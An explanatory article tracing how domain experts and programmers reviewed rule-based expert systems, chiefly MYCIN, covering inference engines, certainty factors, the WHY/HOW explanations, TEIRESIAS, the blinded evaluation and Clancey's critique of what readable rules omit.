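# How domain experts and programmers review rule-based expert systems, and where the review helps safety

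## What a rule-based expert system is and who can review it

A rule-based expert system is a computer program that draws conclusions about a case from if-then rules written by people. The approach grew out of work at Stanford University in the 1960s and 1970s. One of the first such programs was DENDRAL, begun in 1965, which helped chemists work out the structure of unknown molecules. MYCIN, begun in 1972, advised physicians on treating infections. Lucas, in *Expert Systems*, lists equipment repair, financial advice and product design as other typical fields.

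Rule-based expert systems appeal to people concerned with safety because humans can read the rules. A physician who has never programmed can object to a rule about drug doses, and a programmer who knows no medicine can follow the steps from a patient's data to a recommendation. Each can vouch for a different part of the system, but not for all of it.

### Rules, facts, engine and trace

Davis and King describe three basic components of a rule-based system in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*. The rule base holds the rules, and a separate store holds the facts about the current case. The inference engine, which they call the interpreter, repeatedly picks a rule that applies to those facts and carries it out, which usually adds a new fact to the store. Most systems also keep an inference trace, the ordered record of which rules and facts led to a conclusion.

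Three invented rules about drug doses will show how the parts work together. They are an illustration and not medical guidance.

- **Rule 1.** If the patient's creatinine clearance (a measure of how fast the kidneys filter the blood) is below 30 millilitres per minute, conclude that kidney function is severely reduced.
- **Rule 2.** If kidney function is severely reduced, and the drug leaves the body mainly through the kidneys, conclude that the drug will build up.
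- **Rule 3.** If the drug will build up, conclude that the patient should receive half the standard dose.

In forward chaining, the engine works from facts to conclusions. Suppose the store records that the patient's clearance is 22 and that the drug leaves through the kidneys. The engine compares the conditions of all three rules with the store. Only Rule 1 matches, so the engine adds "kidney function is severely reduced". With that fact in the store, Rule 2 matches on the next pass, and the engine adds "the drug will build up". Rule 3 then matches and yields the half dose. The engine stops after a further pass produces nothing new.

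Backward chaining starts with a question and works back to the facts needed to answer it. In this example, the question is whether the patient should receive half the standard dose. The engine searches for a rule with that conclusion and finds Rule 3, which depends on whether the drug will build up. Rule 2 could settle that, but it requires the state of the kidneys, which Rule 1 determines from the clearance. No rule supplies the clearance, so the program prompts the user, who types 22. This satisfies Rule 1, so the engine returns to Rule 2, prompts the user for how the drug leaves the body, and then applies Rule 3 to conclude that the patient should receive the half dose.

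*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the project's collected papers, points out that the logic is equally valid in both directions but the program behaves quite differently. The difference shows up when the user types 80 instead of 22. Rule 1 fails, so Rule 2 fails on its first condition and the program never asks about the drug. In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe writes that MYCIN's builders deliberately avoided unnecessary questions this way, putting the most widely used conditions first in each new rule as a screen. A reviewer who later opens the record of such a case will find nothing about how the drug leaves the body, because nobody entered that information.

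### Why researchers kept the knowledge apart from the program

A programmer of the 1960s could have written the three dosing rules straight into a procedure, and the earliest expert systems came close to that. Lucas writes that this interweaves the specialist's knowledge with the algorithms that apply it, so that adapting the system becomes impractical when views in the field change. Davis and King report that DENDRAL's first, procedural version was so inflexible that the team rewrote the system as rules. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, MYCIN's builders made it a design goal that people could add or correct medical knowledge without touching program code. Keeping the rules separate from the code also let them remove the medical rules and reuse the remaining engine, under the name EMYCIN, for other subjects. Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, who led the work, wrote in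 their 1984 *Preface* that the project had tested whether rules were enough for high performance, flexibility and understandability, and had found that they were. They were judging their own project, and a system can have some of these qualities without the others.

### Certainty factors

Unlike the dosing rules, much expert knowledge is not categorical. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* recounts that the physicians who supplied MYCIN's rules used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". To record this uncertainty, the team used certainty factors. A certainty factor is a number from -1 to 1, attached to a rule or a conclusion, that shows how strongly the evidence counts for or against it. A value of 1 means the conclusion is certain, -1 means the evidence has ruled it out, and 0 means there is either no evidence or an even balance.

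Two pieces of arithmetic do most of the work. When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, the combined factor is

x + y(1 - x).

The first rule leaves a gap between x and full certainty, and the second rule closes a fraction y of that gap. Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* illustrates this with a Mr. Holmes, whose two neighbours phone to say that his burglar alarm is sounding. One is a practical joker, and his call supports "alarm" with a factor of 0.5. The other is more reliable, and her call has a factor of 0.9. Together they give 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. The order of the calls makes no difference, and the total can never exceed 1.

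When rules form a chain, the engine multiplies the certainty factors along it. If a further rule leads from "alarm" to "burglary" with a factor of 0.99, the factor for burglary is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. When a rule has several conditions that must all hold, the engine uses the lowest of their factors as their combined certainty. If "kidney function is severely reduced" stood at 0.9 and "the drug leaves through the kidneys" at 0.7, the engine would use 0.7 for the conditions of Rule 2.

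The formula for combining rules has a property that is easy to miss when reading them one at a time. Ten rules with a modest factor of 0.3 each, all pointing the same way, yield 1 - 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. MYCIN's builders knew of this rapid climb towards 1 and judged that it never became serious for infectious disease, though they thought other fields might need a different formula. (The formula also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent; where they share a source, it counts the same evidence twice.)

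Contrary evidence caused more trouble because MYCIN originally totalled the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted one total from the other. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring the first total to 0.999. A single opposing rule with a factor of 0.8 then reduced the result to 0.199, just under the 0.2 cut-off for treating a conclusion as known. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports that this occasionally led to incorrect inferences. From about 1977 the team used a revised formula for factors of opposite sign, (x + y) / (1 - min(|x|, |y|)), which gives about 0.99 for the same evidence. A physician who reviewed all the rules involved could not have noticed the fault, because the subtraction and the cut-off were part of the engine.

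An expert who approves a factor of 0.7 also has to interpret the number. Shortliffe describes it as a degree of belief. Heckerman argues that it represents a change in belief, and shows that the formula for combining rules follows from probability theory if a positive factor CF multiplies the odds of the conclusion by 1 / (1 - CF). On Heckerman's reading, 0.7 multiplies the odds by about 3.3, which raises the probability of a disease from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent, or from 50 per cent to about 77 per cent. An expert who takes 0.7 to mean "70 per cent likely" has approved a different claim from the one the arithmetic implements.

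### Two reviewers with different questions

A domain expert, such as a kidney specialist, checks whether a rule is true of the subject, for example whether 30 is the right threshold, and whether halving the dose suits every drug that the kidneys clear or only some. The expert can't settle these questions by reading the program, because it contains only what somebody put there.

A programmer checks whether the conclusion follows from the rules and the inputs. This includes checking whether the engine applied Rule 2 only after both of its conditions held, whether "below 30" in the specification became "below 30" or "30 or below" in the code, and what happens when the clearance is missing. The programmer can answer these questions through logic and testing, without making medical judgments about kidneys. The programmer is often a knowledge engineer, the person who turned the expert's knowledge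 into rules, and so may be checking their own translation.

The programmer and the specialist can disagree about a system and both be right. If the threshold for the half dose should be 40 but is set too low, a patient with a clearance of 35 may get the full dose. The programmer can then show that the system followed its rules, and the specialist can show that the patient received too much of the drug.

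### Four things to review

How much a domain expert or a programmer can check depends on whether they are reviewing a single rule, the chain of rules behind one conclusion, the whole rule base, or the data that users enter.

A single rule is the easiest thing to check. MYCIN's builders found it useless to ask their medical collaborators to "tell us all that you know". Instead, they discussed difficult patients, drew out one inference at a time and wrote each as a rule. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that the experts could then examine and criticise the rules without difficulty. This is the builders' recollection rather than a measurement, and the experts were largely reading rules they had supplied. Someone else's rule is harder to read, and as more specialists joined, the team began to store each rule's author, references to the literature and, for complicated rules whose English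 version was cryptic, a justification in plain prose.

Both reviewers can check the inference trace, which shows the chain of rules behind one conclusion. A programmer can redo each step on paper. A specialist can compare the reasoning with a real patient, which often jogs the memory when a general statement does not. A specialist who had accepted Rule 2 might see it applied to a patient on dialysis and object that the dialysis machine is already removing the drug. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* reports that the physicians working on MYCIN preferred rules to an earlier network design partly because chained rules produced lines of reasoning that they could follow and criticise. But a trace contains only the rules that the engine used. If nobody has written a rule about dialysis, the trace won't show that one is missing, and the reviewer has to think of it unprompted.

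The whole rule base is much harder to review than a single rule, even when every rule in it is short and clear. Rules do not call one another directly. Each one leaves a fact in the common store, where any other rule may use it. Davis and King value this arrangement because it keeps rules modular, but they acknowledge that even for very simple tasks, the overall behaviour may not be at all evident from a review of the rules. Their example is a set of five rules for adding two single-digit numbers. An ordinary procedure does this in five lines that a beginner can follow. The rule version, which also stores its results for later use, needs an unintuitive condition just to ensure that one starting step happens only once, and it writes seven new rules while adding 4 and 2. They conclude that rules are generally less transparent than the equivalent procedure for understanding what a system does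 as a whole.

Certainty factors add a further complication. Suppose an expert believes that any of three signs supports a diagnosis with a factor of 0.5. For a patient with all three signs, a single rule with "or" between them gives the diagnosis a factor of 0.5, while three separate rules, the normal practice in MYCIN, give it 0.875. Each of the three rules looks right by itself, but the expert may not have intended the combined result. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges the discrepancy but expresses doubt that it would matter much in practice.

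The data usually arrive after the domain expert and the programmer have finished their review. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes engineers helping experts build a system that other people then use. Those users typed in the facts, and MYCIN treated their answers as fully certain unless they added a number to show doubt. One of its questions was whether an earlier dose of a drug had been "adequate". The rules that used the answer depended on the physician at the keyboard and the expert who wrote the rule meaning the same thing by that word. The builders encouraged rule writers to add clarifications, but admitted that they could not guarantee to remove the ambiguity.

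Missing data can do as much harm as wrong data. Shortliffe explains that MYCIN's engine ignored a rule when a user answered "unknown" and the truth of the rule's conditions stayed uncertain. An engine that treated the dosing rules this way would fail to recommend a lower dose for a patient whose clearance nobody had measured, and a hurried reader could mistake the lack of a warning for approval of the full dose.

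### Verification and validation

Engineers check rule-based expert systems in two ways. Verification means checking that a system is built as specified and that its rules are consistent and complete. Validation means checking that its conclusions are right for real cases.

Programmers do most of the verification, and software can do part of it. A program could check the dosing rules and report that none of them covers a patient with a clearance of 45. The specialist then has to decide whether that patient needs a rule, because that is a medical question. Validation needs the specialist from the start. It also needs a set of real patients for whom somebody has established the right dose by other means, since reading the rules can't provide this.

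Passing verification does not guarantee passing validation, or vice versa. If the specification and the code both set a threshold of 30, the rule passes verification even if patients at 35 are being overdosed. A rule base can also give the right dose to every patient in a trial and still contain two contradictory rules, if no patient in the trial met the conditions of both.

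## 1972 to 1979: rules in English and programs that explain their conclusions

MYCIN was the first full attempt at a rule base that specialists could review. DENDRAL had grown out of a program that searched through possible molecules, whereas Newell's foreword to the project's collected papers describes MYCIN as purely rule-based. Wyatt, of University College London, later called it the first detailed case study of a large medical rule-based system that handled uncertainty. According to *Additional Knowledge Structures*, a physician who consulted MYCIN answered 20 to 70 questions about a patient. The program then listed the organisms most likely to be causing the infection and recommended drugs. It dealt first with blood infections and later with meningitis.

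Its explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that Shortliffe added a command, RULE, which displayed the rule that had prompted the current question, written in LISP, the team's programming language. At their weekly meetings the team realised that the same rule in English would give a physician part of the reason for the question. In 1973 Gorry, who had worked on a kidney-disease program at MIT, argued that experts could improve such programs directly only if they could see and correct each step and fact behind a conclusion. Randall Davis, then writing his thesis on the project, replaced RULE with two commands, WHY and HOW.

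### From LISP to English

The team built every rule from a library of 60 standard functions. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) uses Rule 009 to show how the translation into English works. The rule identifies an organism from its shape and its response to the Gram stain, a laboratory dye.

| Part of Rule 009 | LISP | English |
|---|---|---|
| First condition | `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)` | The gram stain of the organism is gramneg |
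| Second condition | `(SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS)` | The morphology of the organism is coccus |
| Conclusion | `(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)` | There is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the identity of the organism is Neisseria |

Each function has a template that lists its slots in order. CONCLUDE has five slots: the object (CNTXT, here an organism), the property, its value, the certainty of the rule's conditions (TALLY), and the rule's own certainty factor. The code stores a factor of 0.8 as 800.

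The programmers also attached an English phrase to every medical term and a phrase with blanks to every function. To translate a condition, the program fills the blanks in the phrase for SAME with the phrases for the other items in the condition. It translates a certainty factor of 0.8 as "strongly suggestive", 0.6 as "suggestive" and 0.1 as "weakly suggestive".

The English therefore comes from the same code that the engine runs, so nobody has to write a separate description that could fall out of date when a rule changes. A physician who reads the translation is reading something very close to the rule itself.

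Programmers still need to help check the stock phrases, because one misleading phrase affects every rule that uses it. Davis concedes in his chapter *Explanation* (1980) that the phrases were often unclear. One rule applied when the category of an organism was "not known with certainty". In the code, this meant a certainty factor of at least 0.2 and below 1, so a category at 0.95 would qualify, though a physician could easily read the phrase as describing real doubt. Davis's solution was to print the numerical range at the end of the explanation.

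### What WHY and HOW look up

To explain a consultation, MYCIN used a record of its inferences that Scott and colleagues call a history tree. Each node was a goal, such as establishing the identity of an organism. The node listed the question put to the user, the rules the engine tried, whether each rule succeeded, and the reason for any failure. When a rule needed a fact that was not yet available, finding that fact became a new goal beneath the rule.

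WHY moves up this tree. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) gives an example from a meningitis case. In question 23, the program asks whether the patient, J. Smith, is a compromised host (someone with weakened defences against infection). The physician types WHY three times before answering.

1. **First WHY.** The program looks up which rule needs the answer, and what that rule concludes. It finds Rule 343: if the patient is not a compromised host, the patient is definitely (1.0) not immunosuppressed. It displays the rule and explains that the answer will help determine whether J. Smith is immunosuppressed.
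2. **Second WHY.** The program performs the same lookup one level higher. The rule that needs to know about immunosuppression is Rule 395: if the patient is not immunosuppressed, the patient has definitely (1.0) not received corticosteroids, a group of drugs that weaken the immune system.
3. **Third WHY.** The fact about corticosteroids leads to Rule 543, which has four conditions. The program checks each against the facts so far and lists three as established: the infection is meningitis, it is bacterial, and the evidence in the case is only circumstantial. The fourth is that the patient is receiving corticosteroids. If so, there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) and a third organism, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

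The physician then answers no. When asked afterwards how it concluded that the patient had not received steroids, the program cites Rule 395 and question 23. It had no separate answer about steroids, but had used two rules, each with a certainty factor of 1, to infer "has not received corticosteroids" from "not a compromised host". That inference ruled out Rule 543. Someone who took "compromised host" to mean, for example, a transplant patient could answer no for a patient on steroids without realising that the program would infer the patient had not received them. The WHY dialogue shows the connection in time to change the answer, if the physician asks.

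HOW moved down the tree, from a conclusion to the reasons for it. Users could type other questions in ordinary English, which the program interpreted using about 50 sentence patterns and a dictionary of about 1,400 words. Scott and colleagues describe a separate lookup for each kind of question.

| Question | What the program looks up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How did it establish a fact? | The rules that concluded the fact, or the user's answer | The gram stain came from the user's answer to question 11 |
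| Why did it not reach a conclusion? | Every rule that could have reached it, and why each failed | Only Rule 33 could conclude streptococcus, and it required a round organism; this one was a rod |
| How did it use a fact? | The rules that mention the fact, sorted by what happened to them | Whether the organism needed air contributed to three rules and made five fail; nine more failed for other reasons |
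| Why did it not ask about something? | The rules that needed the information, and why the engine never got to them | Only Rule 109 needed the blood count, and no goal in the case led to that rule |

The second kind of question is especially useful to a reviewer. The history tree includes the rules that failed, so it can show why an expected conclusion is missing, which a list of successful steps can't. In one example, a user asks why the program did not use Rule 112. The answer shows that Rule 112 needed the organism's identity to determine its category, but establishing the identity led through three other rules back to the category. The engine skipped Rule 112 to avoid this loop, which a reader could not have guessed from that rule alone.

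Davis put accuracy ahead of readability. *Explanation* describes a temptation to "dress things up just a bit" where MYCIN's behaviour was unimpressive, and rejects it because people needed the explanations for debugging. The design assumes that replaying the program's steps explains its behaviour, if the level of detail is right. This worked for rules, but complex LISP code handled much of the final choice of drugs, and WHY and HOW could not explain that code. The commands also could not give the medical reason behind a rule.

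Long chains posed another problem, because users did not want to read every trivial step. Davis let them ask for a shorter explanation, measuring the size of each step as

−log(CF).

A step with a certainty factor of 1 has size zero, and weaker inferences have larger sizes. Davis acknowledged that the measure was imperfect because it did not account for what the user already knew, and he provided an EXPLAIN command to restore the detail. In the steroid case, rules 343 and 395 both have size zero, so a shortened explanation could go straight from the compromised host to the likely organisms, omitting the steps that might make a physician reconsider the answer.

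### TEIRESIAS: from a disputed conclusion to a new rule

Davis built another program, TEIRESIAS, to help experts correct the rules without going through a programmer. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) prints an entire session. The patient has bacteria in the blood that entered through the digestive tract and were not acquired in hospital. MYCIN names *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert objects that *Pseudomonas* does not belong on the list and that *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a type of *Proteus* are missing.

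TEIRESIAS starts with the organism that should not be there. It displays Rule 184, which produced the conclusion, and prompts the expert to say whether the rule is correct. The expert says the rule is correct but its first condition should have failed. That condition requires the organism's category to be unknown, and the expert thinks MYCIN should have identified the category as Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*.

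TEIRESIAS then looks up the rules that could have drawn that conclusion. It finds two, Rules 50 and 116, and marks the condition that stopped each one. Rule 50, for example, covers only infections acquired in hospital. The expert accepts both rules as correct and agrees that neither should have applied, so a rule must be missing. The expert now has the specific task of writing a rule that concludes Enterobacteriaceae and applies to this patient. Davis contrasts this with asking an expert, "What should I know about the patient?" In *Explanation*, the expert reaches the same point in the same case using only HOW.

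The expert types the new rule in English, with two conditions: the infection is primary bacteremia (an infection of the blood), and the sample came from a normally sterile site. TEIRESIAS matches the words to MYCIN's standard functions, generates LISP, and translates the result back into English for approval. Its first attempt wrongly has four conditions, one of which restricts the rule to infections acquired in hospital. That condition would have excluded the patient who prompted the rule. The expert spots the errors in the translation and corrects them with a simple editor, without reading any LISP.

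Next, TEIRESIAS compares the rule with a rule model, a statistical summary that the program compiles from the existing rules on one topic. The model for an organism's category summarises six rules and records which properties their conditions usually mention and which tend to occur together. Rules that mention the site of the sample and the type of infection usually also mention how the organism entered the body. The new rule does not, so TEIRESIAS offers to add this condition. The expert agrees, and the program fills in "GI", for the digestive tract, from the patient's record. It also points out that such rules usually draw a conclusion about the organism's identity, but the expert declines to add one.

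Davis pointed out that although the value "GI" ensures that the rule works for the current patient, the right condition may be broader. The comparison also relies on the existing rules being correct and a good guide to future ones. If they aren't, it can lead an expert to repeat an old mistake. TEIRESIAS could also list the topics with the fewest rules, such as one organism with only two. But Davis saw no easy way to tell from the rule base alone whether two rules were too few, because three or four might cover all there is to know about some subjects.

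Finally, the expert types a reason for the change. Davis explains that MYCIN's experts had sometimes been astonished by an old rule and wondered why anyone had added it. TEIRESIAS stores the reason with the author's name, the date and the case. It then runs the consultation again with the saved answers, and this time *Pseudomonas* disappears from the results and the two missing organisms appear. One rule has fixed three errors, because a known category blocks Rule 184 and allows another rule to succeed.

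The session shows that the method can work, but it is a demonstration rather than a trial. Davis created the fault by deleting a rule from a working rule base, and the expert who logs in is "Dr. Davis". The final check covers only one patient. Davis writes that he had considered only briefly how a new rule might affect the rest of the rule base. Later rule-checking programs addressed this problem.

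### The blinded evaluation

While Davis worked on correcting rules, other members of the team tested MYCIN's advice. *The Problem of Evaluation* describes two early studies, each of 15 patients with blood infections. Five Stanford specialists judged the advice in the first study, and ten specialists, five of them from Stanford, judged it in the second. Approval was about 75 per cent both times, which the team found disappointing. But the judges knew they were assessing a computer and may have been stricter as a result. Also, nobody knew how a human specialist would have scored.

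*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) dealt with both problems. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, including bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infections. The team wrote a detailed summary of each case. Five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed treatment from the summaries. The researchers ran MYCIN on the same information and added the treatment the hospital had given, making ten prescriptions for each patient.

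Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. They saw the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, and were not told who had written them or that one prescriber was a program. Each judge first recommended a treatment, then rated every prescription as equivalent to that recommendation, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

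| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Hospital's actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
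| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty members averaged 55.5 per cent, so MYCIN's 65 per cent was a strong result. The specialists often disagreed with one another, which also matters when interpreting the earlier 75 per cent. In one of the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it prescribed penicillin alone. Four judges had done the same, while the other four wanted to add a second drug.

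The comparison was small, though, and MYCIN led the best faculty member by two ratings out of 80. Ratings differed significantly among the ten prescribers (F = 3.29, p < 0.01), but this does not establish that MYCIN was better than any particular specialist. The hospital's physicians also covered every treatable organism, but partly by prescribing broadly. In eight cases they used two or three drugs, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

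The study tested MYCIN's conclusions, not its rules. The judges saw prescriptions without the rules or traces behind them, so their ratings covered the combined effect of the rules, the engine, the LISP code for choosing drugs and the information in the summaries. A faulty rule could escape notice because none of the ten patients met its conditions, or because the resulting treatment was acceptable anyway. Davis's deleted rule illustrates the second possibility. Without it, MYCIN listed the wrong organisms, but a drug chosen for *E. coli* might also have worked against the missing ones, leaving a judge who saw only the prescription no reason to object. *The Problem of Evaluation* therefore treats correct advice and correct reasoning as separate things to assess.

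### What physicians wanted

The researchers also wanted to know what would persuade physicians to use such a program. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians in connection with a course on medical computing that Stanford held in August 1980. Of these, 85 had registered for the course, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty and local physicians who had not. Those 61 were 41 per cent of the 149 unregistered physicians whom the researchers contacted.

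The physicians rated 15 possible requirements for a consultation program on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, at 1.42, and being portable and available at any time ranked second, at 1.14. Never making an error in planning treatment (−0.25) and never making an incorrect diagnosis (−0.45) ranked near the bottom. Becoming the standard for acceptable practice ranked last, at −0.80.

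Physicians cared more about explanations than about freedom from error, perhaps because they expected to remain in charge and to use the explanation to decide when to overrule the program. The survey recorded what they wanted from such programs in general and did not test whether an explanation helped them notice a wrong recommendation. More than half of the sample had chosen to attend a course on the subject, although physicians outside the course gave similar ratings on this part of the questionnaire.

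### What the builders believed by 1979

By 1979 MYCIN's builders believed that experts could maintain a system like theirs by reading and correcting its rules. MYCIN kept medical knowledge separate from the engine, so if the engine was sound, a wrong conclusion had to come from a wrong or missing rule, and a physician could find the problem by following the trace. Davis described the expert's task as debugging reasoning rather than code, and thought an example rule and a brief account of backward chaining would be enough preparation.

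Davis also set limits on the claim. The expert had to be able to understand how the engine worked, at least in outline, and the engine had to be free of faults. Correcting one rule at a time suited a nearly finished rule base with a few gaps, but Davis thought it better to work on groups of rules at an early stage, when whole areas of the subject were still missing.

The blinded evaluation gave the belief some support, because after years of case-by-case revision the rule base gave advice that compared well with that of specialists. Yu and colleagues partly credited frequent additions and changes, which kept the rules more up to date than any textbook. However, the physicians and programmers who made those changes belonged to the same project and met every week.

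## 1979 to 1993: what a readable rule leaves out

William Clancey, who joined the MYCIN project in 1975, tried to use its rules to teach people who had not helped write them. *Transfer of Rule-Based Expertise Through a Tutorial Dialogue* (Clancey, 1979) describes GUIDON, the program he built to do this. GUIDON discussed a patient's case with a medical student, generated teaching material from the rules and kept an estimate of what the student knew. MYCIN performed well and could already explain its conclusions, so Clancey expected to reuse its explanation commands largely unchanged, but they were of little help to students. GUIDON could display any rule, but it could not explain why the rule was correct or why the program asked its questions in a particular order, because the rule base did not contain that information.

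### The tetracycline rule

Clancey had run into the same problem as a newcomer. In April 1975 he wrote an essay about a rule that puzzled him: if the patient is less than 8 years old, do not prescribe tetracycline (an antibiotic). Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. In 1983 Clancey set out the steps that the rule omits:

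1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug collects in the child's growing bones, through a chemical process called chelation.
3. The permanent teeth turn dark.
4. Dark teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
5. The physician should therefore not prescribe the drug.

The rule goes straight from the child's age to the prescription. A programmer can still verify that MYCIN applies it correctly, for instance by testing patients aged 7 and exactly 8. A physician who knows about the teeth can supply the missing steps from memory. Anyone else can only compare the rule with other statements of it. They can't judge whether 8 is the right age (Clancey's 1993 paper gives it as 7), whether a short course of the drug does the same harm, or whether other antibiotics need a similar rule.

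A reader who doesn't know the reason for a rule can't tell when to make an exception. Clancey points out that tetracycline won't kill a young patient but the infection might. A physician who knows that the rule against giving children tetracycline protects their teeth may decide to break it to save a child's life. Someone who assumes that the drug poisons children would hesitate. The inference trace would not show which of them is right, because it only repeats the rule.

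Asking the expert doesn't always recover the missing steps. Clancey found that physicians often could not explain rules they believed and followed, or gave a reason only slowly and tentatively. He concluded that they followed the rules without reasoning through the steps. The steps are the same for every patient, so an experienced physician doesn't need to think about them.

An expert explaining a rule has to stop somewhere. A full explanation of the tetracycline rule, for example, soon leads into the theory of chemical bonding. A memorable reason for a rule can also be false. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited that explanation, but the sign is still useful. A reviewer therefore has to check a rule and the reason for it separately.

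Some rules need less justification than this. Clancey sorted MYCIN's rules into four groups:

- **Identification rules** classify something by its properties, as when laboratory findings suggest the genus of a bacterium.
- **World fact rules** rest on common knowledge, such as that male patients are not pregnant.
- **Domain fact rules** follow from medical definitions. For example, a patient who swallows a drug that the gut absorbs poorly has not had an adequate dose.
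- **Causal rules**, such as the tetracycline rule, depend on an underlying process that the rule doesn't describe.

Certainty factors are also harder to review in causal rules. Clancey writes that the factors in these rules generally combine probability with a judgment of costs and benefits. An expert might give an organism a higher factor partly because it would be dangerous to leave untreated, not just because it is common. A specialist who checked the factor against infection statistics could then think it too high, even though the rule's author had set it that way deliberately.

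### Conditions that do different jobs

Another of Clancey's examples, Rule 535, has five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available (no laboratory culture shows an organism).
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is older than 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five hold, there is evidence for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

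Only the fifth of the rule's five conditions is evidence for the two organisms, although in English all five read like medical evidence. The fourth is a screening clause, a condition that stops the program from asking a pointless question. The rule's author assumed that children are not alcoholics and put the age condition first so that the program would not ask a four-year-old's physician about drinking. If the fourth and fifth conditions were swapped, the rule would apply to the same patients, but the program would start asking about children's drinking.

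A reviewer could easily mistake the age limit for a medical claim that alcoholism raises the risk only in adults. The limit also has a medical effect, because the rule can never apply to a 16-year-old who drinks heavily. Other screening clauses are safer. For example, MYCIN checks whether a patient has had any surgery before asking about neurosurgery, which is a kind of surgery by definition. The link between age and alcoholism is a generalisation with exceptions, and Clancey suggests giving it a certainty factor. He recommends moving such assumptions into their own rules, so that a physician could read "a patient who is not an adult is probably not an alcoholic" and object to it.

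Clancey also wrote a small program that supplied reasons for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis. It removed the screening clauses and related the rest to the usual course of an infection: an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. Its explanation for Rule 535 was that alcoholics inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which carries organisms into the lungs, and that their defences against infection are weak. Nothing in this explanation depends on being over 17, so a reviewer who read it could work out that the age limit was there to control the questions MYCIN asked.

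### Strategy hidden in the order

The order of the first three conditions in Rule 535 also makes MYCIN work from general categories of disease to specific ones. To determine whether the infection is meningitis, MYCIN's engine first tries every rule that could identify the infection. It then moves on to whether the meningitis is bacterial, and after that to the particular organism. This is a sensible way to diagnose an infection, but it is not explicit in any rule. The rule base did not even include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

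Another rule, Rule 092, controls the whole consultation. Its conditions make the engine gather information about the patient's cultures, then decide which organisms need treatment, then consider organisms that the cultures have not shown. Clancey calls it a procedure, although it is written as an if-then rule. A reviewer who read its conditions as an unordered list of facts would miss its purpose.

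*The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981), by contrast, calls the order of the rules themselves "completely arbitrary". The engine tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. In one consultation the program asked, in order, about neurosurgery, crowded housing, alcoholism, infection in hospital, two throat and ear conditions, removal of the spleen, and burns. A student watching these questions could not tell which parts of the order reflected medical thinking and which were accidents of data entry. WHY did not help, since it only displayed the rule that used the answer.

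Repetition hid other principles in MYCIN's rules. In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger (1981) found 40 pairs of rules that differed in whether laboratory evidence was available. In each pair, one rule used circumstantial evidence, such as alcoholism, when no culture showed an organism, and the other gave the same evidence less weight when a culture did. The principle is that circumstantial evidence counts for less, but still counts, when there is laboratory evidence. A physician could have assessed that principle quickly if it had been written down, but to find it in MYCIN they would have had to compare the rules in pairs.

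### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey grouped what was missing into three kinds of knowledge. He illustrated them with Rule 543, the steroid rule from the WHY dialogue.

| Missing knowledge | What it covers | For the steroid rule | What a reviewer could then check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The plan for choosing what to consider next | Look for factors that widen the list of possible causes | Whether the program asks about steroids at a sensible point |
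| Structure | The categories that connect the plan to the medical facts | Steroid use is one way of being a compromised host; the organisms are unusual causes of bacterial meningitis | Whether steroids and the organisms are in the right categories |
| Support | The reason the rule is correct | Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause infection | Whether the causal claim is true and covers this patient |

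The gaps also made the rules harder to change. Clancey reported in 1981 that people other than the original authors had trouble modifying them. One cause was what he called concept broadening, in which authors gradually stretch the meaning of a term. In MYCIN, "significance" came to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination. The program's advice could stay correct, because each author knew what effect a new rule should have. But nothing in the English translation would show a reader that the word had two meanings.

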